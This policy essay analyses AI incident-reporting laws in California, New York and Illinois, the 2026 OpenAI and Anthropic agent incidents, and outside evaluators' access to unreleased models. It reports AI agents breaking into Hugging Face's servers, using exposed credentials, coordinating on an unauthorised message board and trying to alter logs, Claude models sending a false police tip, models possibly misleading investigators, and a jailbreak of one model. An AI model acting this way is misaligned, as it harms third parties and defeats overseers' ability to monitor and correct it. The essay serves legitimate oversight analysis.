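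A report may lose some of its confidentiality when a state shares it with another government. California's exemption from disclosure covers reports submitted to its own office under its own law, and might not cover a copy sent by New York. New York exempts reports that its office shares with another government, but only under New York's records law, which does not govern California. A general exemption for trade secrets or security might still protect the copy. If a copy went to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act and its exceptions would apply. The EEOC's 2012 model agreement required the recipient of a file to follow the confidentiality duties of the agency that supplied it, and the three states could adopt the same rule. Their reporting laws do not require an agreement with one another or with CAISSI, so the offices would have to start the negotiation themselves.

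### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the Act that covers its safety framework, its published reports on new models and its summaries of risk from internal use. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

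The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor's report must explain any material deviation, assess the developer's internal controls and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it.

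A private firm that the developer selects and pays may know more about the developer's safety practices than the state does. Quinn Emanuel's investigation of Cruise had a similar weakness, though Illinois's independence rules are stricter than any that applied to that investigation. A developer can also replace a critical auditor the next year. Publishing the report should discourage this somewhat, because outsiders could ask why the auditor had changed.

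*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) reports that California's legislature passed AB 1405 and SB 813 in August 2026. Both bills still had to get past the governor to become law. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set minimum standards for audits under any state statute (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). That version would have regulated auditors without making any frontier developer hire one, since SB 53 does not require audits. Its main value would have been to prepare a supply of competent auditors in case the state later required audits.

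### No duty to investigate or keep evidence

LaRoche's main criticism is that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. The text of the statutes supports this criticism. Officials in each state must "review" the reports that developers submit, but an official could satisfy that duty by reading the paragraph about the infusion pumps and filing it.

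The evidence might be gone by the time an official wanted to know more. The company could have retrained the model to stop the behaviour and deleted the earlier version, and its logging system might routinely overwrite old records. None of the reporting sections forbids this. Under general American litigation rules, a company that expects a lawsuit normally has to preserve relevant evidence, and an injured patient would make a lawsuit likely. The company would have much less reason to expect one if an agent deceived its developer but hurt nobody, although investigators might learn more from that incident.

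Illinois sets retention periods for compliance records but apparently not for records of what a model did. A large developer must keep its full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, and any information it redacts from a published document for five years.

The safety frameworks offer a partial remedy. In all three states a large developer must publish a framework that covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. A promise in the framework to keep logs and a copy of the model for two years would therefore be enforceable. But the developer decides whether to make that promise, and its lawyers may prefer vaguer wording. In Illinois the framework duty starts only in 2028, when the auditor could begin checking whether the developer keeps such promises. Even then, an annual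 audit might come months after the logs had disappeared.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen other contributors, presents California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It says that how the state sorts incident information is one of the early design choices that will shape its risk management for years, and that the state still needs to get sufficient information on serious incidents. One contributor has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which may help with this.

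Both arguments are reasonable, and both make the lack of a duty to preserve evidence harder to defend. Requiring developers to keep their logs would not dictate how they build or test a model, so it would avoid most of the problem with detailed rules that Bailey describes. Without the logs, officials can check a company's account of an incident only against what its employees remember. Storage might be expensive for a system with millions of users, but the law could limit the duty to records connected with a reported incident and end it when the state closes its review.

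New York may be able to act fastest, because its office can make rules without new legislation. Morrison Foerster describes this authority as broad and says it includes additional reporting or publication requirements. A duty to preserve logs may not count as either, so a developer might challenge it in court. The office could reduce that risk by requiring a second, fuller report some weeks after each incident with the relevant logs attached, since developers would have to keep the logs to attach them.

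## The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and who investigated them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests, such as filing visa applications with the State Department and sending Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

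Both developers investigated themselves and decided how much to tell outsiders, though OpenAI also let in three outside researchers for six days. The FTC used its legal powers to demand evidence from both companies, but it was looking for consumer protection violations, not the causes of the incidents.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When the developer found it | When the developer told those affected |
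|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 21 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October |
| Visa applications to the State Department | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October |

### Who heard about the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced the agents to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity on its own network, and staff linked the activity to the break-in the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and announced its involvement by 21 July.

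OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating with one another, and the company restarted its tests within days.

The owners of other services besides Hugging Face also had an interest in the facts. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public notice to say that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It promised to keep notifying the owners of such services directly. Those owners depended on OpenAI's goodwill, because the United States has no general rule that a developer must disclose dangerous behaviour by its models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*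 (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists narrower duties that might apply, such as state laws on leaks of personal data. Public companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

California's frontier AI law was already in force, but state officials said the break-in did not meet its threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Their view fits the law's narrow definition. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November 2026 that no AI breakout had clearly met the threshold in any of the three state laws. California therefore had no mandatory report to review, although OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident".

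OpenAI notified the European Union, although it is unclear whether the AI Act required this. The act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes a break-in that caused no injury or major damage, but the European Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The office can demand documents, so it may learn more about the break-in by OpenAI's agents than California does, even though the company is based there.

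### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI ran the main investigation, with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings about what the agents had done on both companies' networks. Separately, OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study why the models behaved as they did.

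Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that they looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. It also says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This is reassuring about the findings, but it confirms that the company under investigation could redact the report.

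OpenAI also chose the week that the investigation covered, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators. That week included the attack on Hugging Face, but not late May, when an OpenAI team had seen warning signs, or the six days after 13 July, when agents were still active in OpenAI's own network. The outside team could therefore say much more about the agents than about why managers had missed the problem. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing its detection and response practices. An accident investigator such as the NTSB would normally set its own scope and examine the company's decisions as well as the machine.

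Even so, the arrangement produced useful evidence. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to Platformer, their report was 91 pages long, and OpenAI had no obligation to publish so much detail. GovAI seems right that the voluntary investigations identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

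Shortly after OpenAI's first announcement, The Decoder reported that METR had proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. The proposal would create work for organisations like METR, but hardly anyone else has experience with this kind of investigation.

### Who heard about Anthropic's incidents

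On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on four kinds of unintended action by its models. Anthropic said that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact, and that it had briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

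A State Department official said that Anthropic had contacted the department on 8 October about 20 visa applications (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). The official said that the department had processed none of them and that the model had used a public form without hacking anything. Philadelphia police said that the false tip had gone to spam and that they had not passed it on for investigation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). They still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

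Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Anthropic discovered it about ten weeks after it was submitted, then told the police within a week or two. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident would have saved only some of the days after the discovery. Better monitoring would have saved far more. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

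The number of incidents may also have slowed the companies down. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reported on 27 September that developers were already examining a large backlog of incidents, some of them on government sites. It is unclear whether the visa-form incidents were among them. If they were, the public learned that government sites were involved about 11 days before Anthropic contacted the State Department.

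The affected agencies had only a small part of the evidence. The State Department had 20 incomplete forms, and the police had one message in a spam folder. Anthropic had the model's instructions and the record of its actions, so most of what outsiders know about why the models submitted these forms comes from Anthropic.

Prosecutors could in theory have demanded more. The main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when no person chose the target. Merken and Scarcella suggest that the Justice Department could instead argue that a company knowingly or recklessly allowed its system to commit a crime. That case would be hard to build on one false tip that nobody acted on.

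### The White House demand

The strongest immediate response to Anthropic's disclosure came from the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called the process "not optional". They also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected bodies and the public.

They did not say what would happen to a company that refused, as Curi and colleagues pointed out. They described the duty as a national security obligation and referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which is a weak basis for a mandate. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, describes the accord the developers signed as non-binding, and Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires such reports. Companies might still comply to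 stay on good terms with the government, but that would help little with a company that had decided to hide an incident.

The demand was also too broad to follow literally. If "incidents" included everything in the developers' backlog, federal officials would receive tens of thousands of reports, most of them trivial. A workable process needed a definition of "incident", a severity threshold and a designated office to receive reports.

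The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, at the meeting where it put Emil Michael in charge of the reporting process, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported a 120-day timetable, which would end in mid-February 2027 if counted from that meeting.

### The October practices

A day after the meeting, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It supplied the definitions that the White House demand lacked.

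A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an agent that steals files because a hacker planted instructions on a web page has not caused a control incident. The definition includes incidents that affect no one outside the company, so it is broader than the NSA's short announcement suggested. A *near miss* is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

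The Hugging Face break-in easily meets the first definition. It is less clear whether the visa applications do. Hoefer thinks they look like a control incident, because Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form and it used the real one when the copy failed to load. But 20 incomplete applications that the department never processed might not be "significant".

Whether the Philadelphia tip was reportable depends more on the word "implicit". Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Most people would say that a ban on inventing evidence for the police was implicit, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue otherwise. The three agencies left a common severity scale for future work.

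The practices on evidence cover what the state laws leave out. In Hoefer's summary, companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. Logs need to resist tampering because, according to Greenblatt, the agents in the OpenAI tests had tried to alter logs. An investigator who relied on records that an agent could change might be reading an altered version.

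Separate practices cover coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, which is useful because the two audiences need different information. A hacked company needs to know quickly which accounts to lock, while a federal agency may want to know whether other developers face the same problem. In another incident, OpenAI took a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. A short first notice to a named contact, followed by a fuller report, would have met both needs.

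### The federal channel by December

In December 2026 the federal government had still not settled on a single process for reporting AI incidents. The October practices created voluntary channels for sharing information with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Michael was still discussing a standard protocol with the developers in mid-November, according to Emergent. A company with an urgent incident could therefore contact any of the three agencies or the White House, and the published rules did not clearly make one of them responsible for investigating.

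The administration had also changed its approach. In October it was relying on legal liability to make companies take safety seriously, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. A month later, Emergent reported, the Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report critical incidents voluntarily. Officials worried that the existing standards for regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing information.

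It is unclear how much this relief would help a developer whose own agent misbehaved. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) said the November discussion was about how to get critical sectors to report attacks carried out with AI. Those sectors would often be the victims. On 8 December, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reported a memo that gave agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting of cyber threats and eased liability for companies. A false police tip is not obviously a cyber threat, so Anthropic might get no protection for reporting another one.

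A presidential memo can tell federal agencies how to use their discretion, but it can't stop California's Attorney General from suing or take away a victim's right to damages. Congress could protect reports more widely by statute. The existing federal law on sharing cyber information was due to expire in December, according to Constantin.

### The FTC and the risk of being candid

The FTC was the only American body to publicly use compulsory powers against both developers. CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission had confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. The investigation had begun that summer, and the FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (October 2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that later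 in October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC can establish facts that the voluntary investigators could not, such as what managers knew in May and whether a company's public statements about its safeguards matched its internal records. But its legal question is whether the company treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. If a developer described its safeguards honestly but still ran a dangerous test, the FTC might close its case without explaining the failure. The FTC also keeps much of what it collects confidential during an investigation, so other developers may learn nothing useful for a long time.

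An enforcement investigation can also make companies less willing to write things down. A good incident report records what failed, when staff noticed and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same details. A company's lawyers might respond by shortening the report or by running the whole investigation under legal privilege, which can keep documents out of court.

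The Super Intelligence Force made this problem worse by mixing the two jobs. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the Force, and in its October statement it told companies to report incidents immediately and to "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities". An engineer who reported a failure to the Force would have good reason to assume the FTC might read the report. An FTC promise of leniency for future reports would not by itself end an investigation already under way.

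These incidents are only weak evidence that enforcement keeps developers from disclosing incidents. The FTC's investigation had started before October, and Anthropic published its report anyway. The company may have judged that the affected agencies would talk about the incident, or that early disclosure would look better than a leak. A company has less reason to be open about an incident that nobody outside it has noticed. Fear of bad publicity may also matter more than fear of regulators, as it did at Cruise, and protection from fines would not remove that fear.

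### GovAI's proposals and the objections

GovAI made seven recommendations on 18 September, three weeks before Anthropic's disclosure. Three concern near misses, independent investigations and safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly and candidly. The other four would cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, make it easier to trace an agent to its developer, specify what data developers must preserve, and require plans to fix failures, with follow-up and lessons shared across the industry.

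OpenAI's experience is a good argument for reporting near misses. What its team observed in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, would have counted as at least a near miss under the October definitions. A duty to report it might have forced someone to write the facts down and show them to senior managers. It is less certain that a government official would have recognised the danger, since the company's own managers did not.

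The obvious objection is that there would be too many reports to read promptly. If developers filed 20,000 reports and an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one person's work. The important report from May could easily have sat unread until August. A sensible rule would require individual reports only for near misses above a set severity and periodic totals for the rest. That rule would need a common severity scale, and Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that transparency will be unreliable until standards exist for reporting and analysing AI incidents.

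Matias and Zhang also object to the scope of New York's law, because it defines frontier models by the resources used to train them. Agents built on openly available models can cause harm without any frontier developer seeing it. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to other companies in the supply chain and consider how much autonomy an agent has and where it operates. GovAI's proposals would improve reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but would do less about agents built on openly available models.

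GovAI would require independent investigations of the kind OpenAI arranged voluntarily, at least for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The investigator could then set the dates and ask about management. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues instead that faulty test environments caused the recent failures and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If he is right, regular security audits might prevent more incidents than long studies of why an agent misbehaved. Thallam still thinks Congress could plausibly set up incident reporting. An independent investigator would also be well placed to find out whether his diagnosis fits a particular case.

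Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists lack reliable methods for dealing with this. Investigators would therefore need the raw records of what an agent did, because they could not rely on its explanations. Few public bodies have staff who can analyse such records for hundreds of agents, so legally required investigations might at first face long delays or depend on the same small group of private experts.

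A safe harbour could encourage companies to report sooner, but it might also protect a company that had been careless. People harmed by an agent would reasonably object if they lost their claims because the company reported promptly. GovAI proposes a pilot, which seems right given how little evidence there is that developers would respond. The protection could stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but still let them prove a violation from other records. It should not cover false or misleading reports, and a company should have to notify the people affected before claiming the protection.

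Such a pilot would work best if the states joined it. A federal promise of leniency would do little to reassure a developer's lawyers if they expected a state attorney general to use the same admissions in a lawsuit.

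## Access to unreleased models for US, UK and independent evaluators

No US statute clearly entitles evaluators to use an unreleased model, so those who test models before release depend on developers for access. By late 2026, CAISSI, UK AISI and several nonprofits had tested such models under agreements with developers, who decided what the evaluators saw. The White House sometimes influenced which foreign evaluators got access. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI in a similar way. They spent six days at the company, looking at a week of evidence that it had picked.

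### Forms of access

The developer usually keeps the model's *weights* (the numbers produced by training that determine how it responds) on its own computers, and outside evaluators send requests to the model remotely. The developer can also give them other kinds of access.

| Form of access | What an evaluator can learn | Main risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product behaves | Very little |
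| Unreleased model | Whether it has dangerous abilities, before the public can use them | Leaks about a coming product |
| Model with safeguards reduced or off | What a user could do after defeating the safeguards | Theft of access to a dangerous version |
| Raw reasoning text | Whether the model considered deceiving its testers | Rivals could imitate the model |
| Internal records and staff | How the company uses and monitors its models | Loss of trade secrets, and embarrassment |
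| Weights | How the model works internally, with no developer watching | Theft of the whole model |

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the reasoning text those models produce before answering, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public details METR could then publish.

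When testing happens also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, wants access like an employee's throughout training. It would gain work from this, but the incident it cites supports its case.

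### Why access is harder to share than a report

Access to an unreleased model is harder to share than an incident report, which California can forward to New York for both offices to read the same afternoon. A second evaluator needs its own connection, computing power and answers from the developer's engineers, often in the busy weeks before a release. Suppose a developer allows ten days for outside tests and two evaluators each need seven. Testing in turn would take 14 days, so the developer has to support both at once, delay the release or turn one away. If it also replaces the model with an improved version on day six, the early results may describe a version that is never released.

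Every evaluator also gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which let software use a model. That key worked only for public models, but a similar theft could expose an unreleased one with its safeguards off. Developers are also a weak point. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, said the developers' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

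Trade secrets create a different difficulty, because the same few evaluators work for competing developers. Some government results are also classified. A federal tester who finds that a model can help design a weapon may be unable to tell a state official or foreign colleague who lacks clearance, even if both are assessing the same model.

### Joint tests by government institutes

At first, the American and British institutes deliberately repeated each other's work. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before their release. Both exercises covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published their findings together.

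The US and UK teams' hacking results for o1 show the value of a second test. The American team gave the model 40 public challenges, and it solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best of the other models tested. The British team used 47 challenges, most of them private. o1 solved 36% of those at the team's "apprentice" level, against 46% for the best comparison model. The teams set different tasks, so both results could be right, but a developer with only one of them might have misjudged how much the model had improved.

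An international network of government AI institutes has tested models jointly on a larger scale. Singapore led an exercise in which institutes from Japan, the UK, Kenya and elsewhere tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to defeat the models' safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. Automated graders and human reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe. The teams concluded that they needed translations better suited to each culture and clearer instructions for reviewers, so some of the variation between languages may have come from the testing itself.

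Anyone could download the two models in that exercise, so the institutes didn't need the developers' permission. The exercise was useful practice in running comparable tests, but it did not show how ten institutes could share one unreleased model.

### The agreements with CAISSI and UK AISI

Anthropic and OpenAI made their agreements with the federal centre in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

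Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release and do related research with the developers, which often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models still unreleased.

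NIST's announcement gives no end date, and no notice period or penalty for a company that withdraws. It also doesn't require developers to wait for results before releasing a model. A company could probably leave with few legal consequences, but it would risk antagonizing a government that has other ways to put pressure on it.

The June 2026 executive order changed little. The White House had considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but CSIS found that the final order set up only a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access.

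UK AISI's position is similar. The British government signed legally non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both the American and British institutes. It had also given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. A developer willing to do the extra work could supply both institutes.

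### The export directive of 12 June 2026

However, the US government could use export law to exclude foreign evaluators. Anthropic had just launched two closely related models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected organisations. On 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). The requirement included "deemed exports", which occur when a foreign person gets controlled technology inside the United States, so it applied to some Anthropic employees.

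The directive was probably slightly narrower than the ban on non-citizens it is often described as, because American export rules do not normally count permanent residents as foreign persons. This made little practical difference, since Anthropic had no effective way to verify its users' nationality (Fortune, 2026) and switched off both models for everyone that night.

The letter's stated reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This fits section 744.22(b) of the export rules, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) understood to be the department's legal basis. That section lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence because of a risk of military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department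 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, called the extension of export controls to AI models, and to access to them, unprecedented.

Anthropic gave a different account of what prompted the letter. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards, that exposed only minor, already known software flaws. The two explanations are compatible, because a jailbreak would make the model more useful to a foreign spy service. But the public cannot check how serious the danger was.

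UK AISI may have unintentionally contributed to the directive, which covered its own staff. It had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and on 9 June one of its team leaders posted that it had jailbroken the model for single questions within a few hours. After two more days of work, it could sometimes get the model, acting as an agent, to take several harmful steps. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear whether this had led to the directive, and that *The Wall Street Journal* attributed the department's alarm to a report from Amazon.

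The controls lasted 18 days.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences; Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, including their foreign employees |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5; Mythos 5 stays limited to approved organisations |

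It is unclear whether UK AISI lost access during those 18 days. Anthropic said it switched off access for its customers and users, but an evaluator may have a separate connection. Even so, the licence requirement had no stated exception for foreign governments, so keeping British testers connected without a licence would have been legally risky. The list in the June 26 letter probably did not help them, because Reddie (2026) describes the list's beneficiaries as major US firms and government agencies. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

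The terms of the settlement are also vague. The June 26 letter says that Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its models, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it doesn't elaborate. A promise about releases could cover who tests a model first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the directive and that none was required to (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore cut off every foreign evaluator in an evening without consulting the State Department, which would have to explain the decision to allies.

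A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. A government guarantee would be better for UK AISI than an agreement with Anthropic alone, since a company cannot promise to disobey an export order. The US government would be unlikely to give up its power to act in an emergency, but it might accept a narrower promise, such as a standing licence for named British testers.

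### The White House request of September 2026

Britain next lost access without a published order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI for testing, although it had given similar American organisations access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. All three models launched on 22 September.

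A senior official told *Politico* that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). But UK AISI had tested Fable 5 before its launch in June, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or it had let foreign testers in once the Americans finished. If foreign testers have to wait, Britain will miss the whole period before release whenever the American review lasts until launch day.

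UK AISI could still test the public versions after release, but normally with safeguards on and too late to influence the launch. METR, a private American nonprofit, evaluated Opus 5.5 before release. The request therefore did not reflect a general worry about sharing the model with outsiders, since it excluded an allied government but not METR.

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its position. Developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the US government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister and says the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, whereas most accounts call it a request. If it was only a request, the companies could legally have refused. They apparently complied, which shows how strongly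 an informal message can influence firms that had seen the June directive.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond two years "unserious". The reversal a few weeks later makes this look too pessimistic, but his underlying argument that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset still fits both episodes. NIST had named the federal centre as industry's main contact for testing, but Commerce's leadership and the White House made the key decisions on foreign access, so an agreement between UK AISI and CAISSI alone would not have prevented either interruption.

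### METR at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI

Independent evaluators gained unusually deep access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR staff access much like its employees'. Six METR employees got workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison is generous because bank examiners represent a regulator and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

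OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | On site, within the scope of each project |
| Control over conclusions | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
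| Control over details | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Openness about limits | METR may disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

In a project with OpenAI, six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

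OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot. The the criticism and the praise both seem fair. A narrow scope can produce a very good answer to one question, but the developer has influenced which question the assessor asks.

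METR published its first results from Anthropic on 5 November. One report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, the aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

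The second report reviewed part of Anthropic's own risk assessment, including a private version. METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). The fact that METR published this disagreement is good evidence that the lack of a veto has a practical effect. The redactions are a more serious limit, because if Anthropic disputed METR's judgement, an outsider could not settle the matter without seeing the missing evidence.

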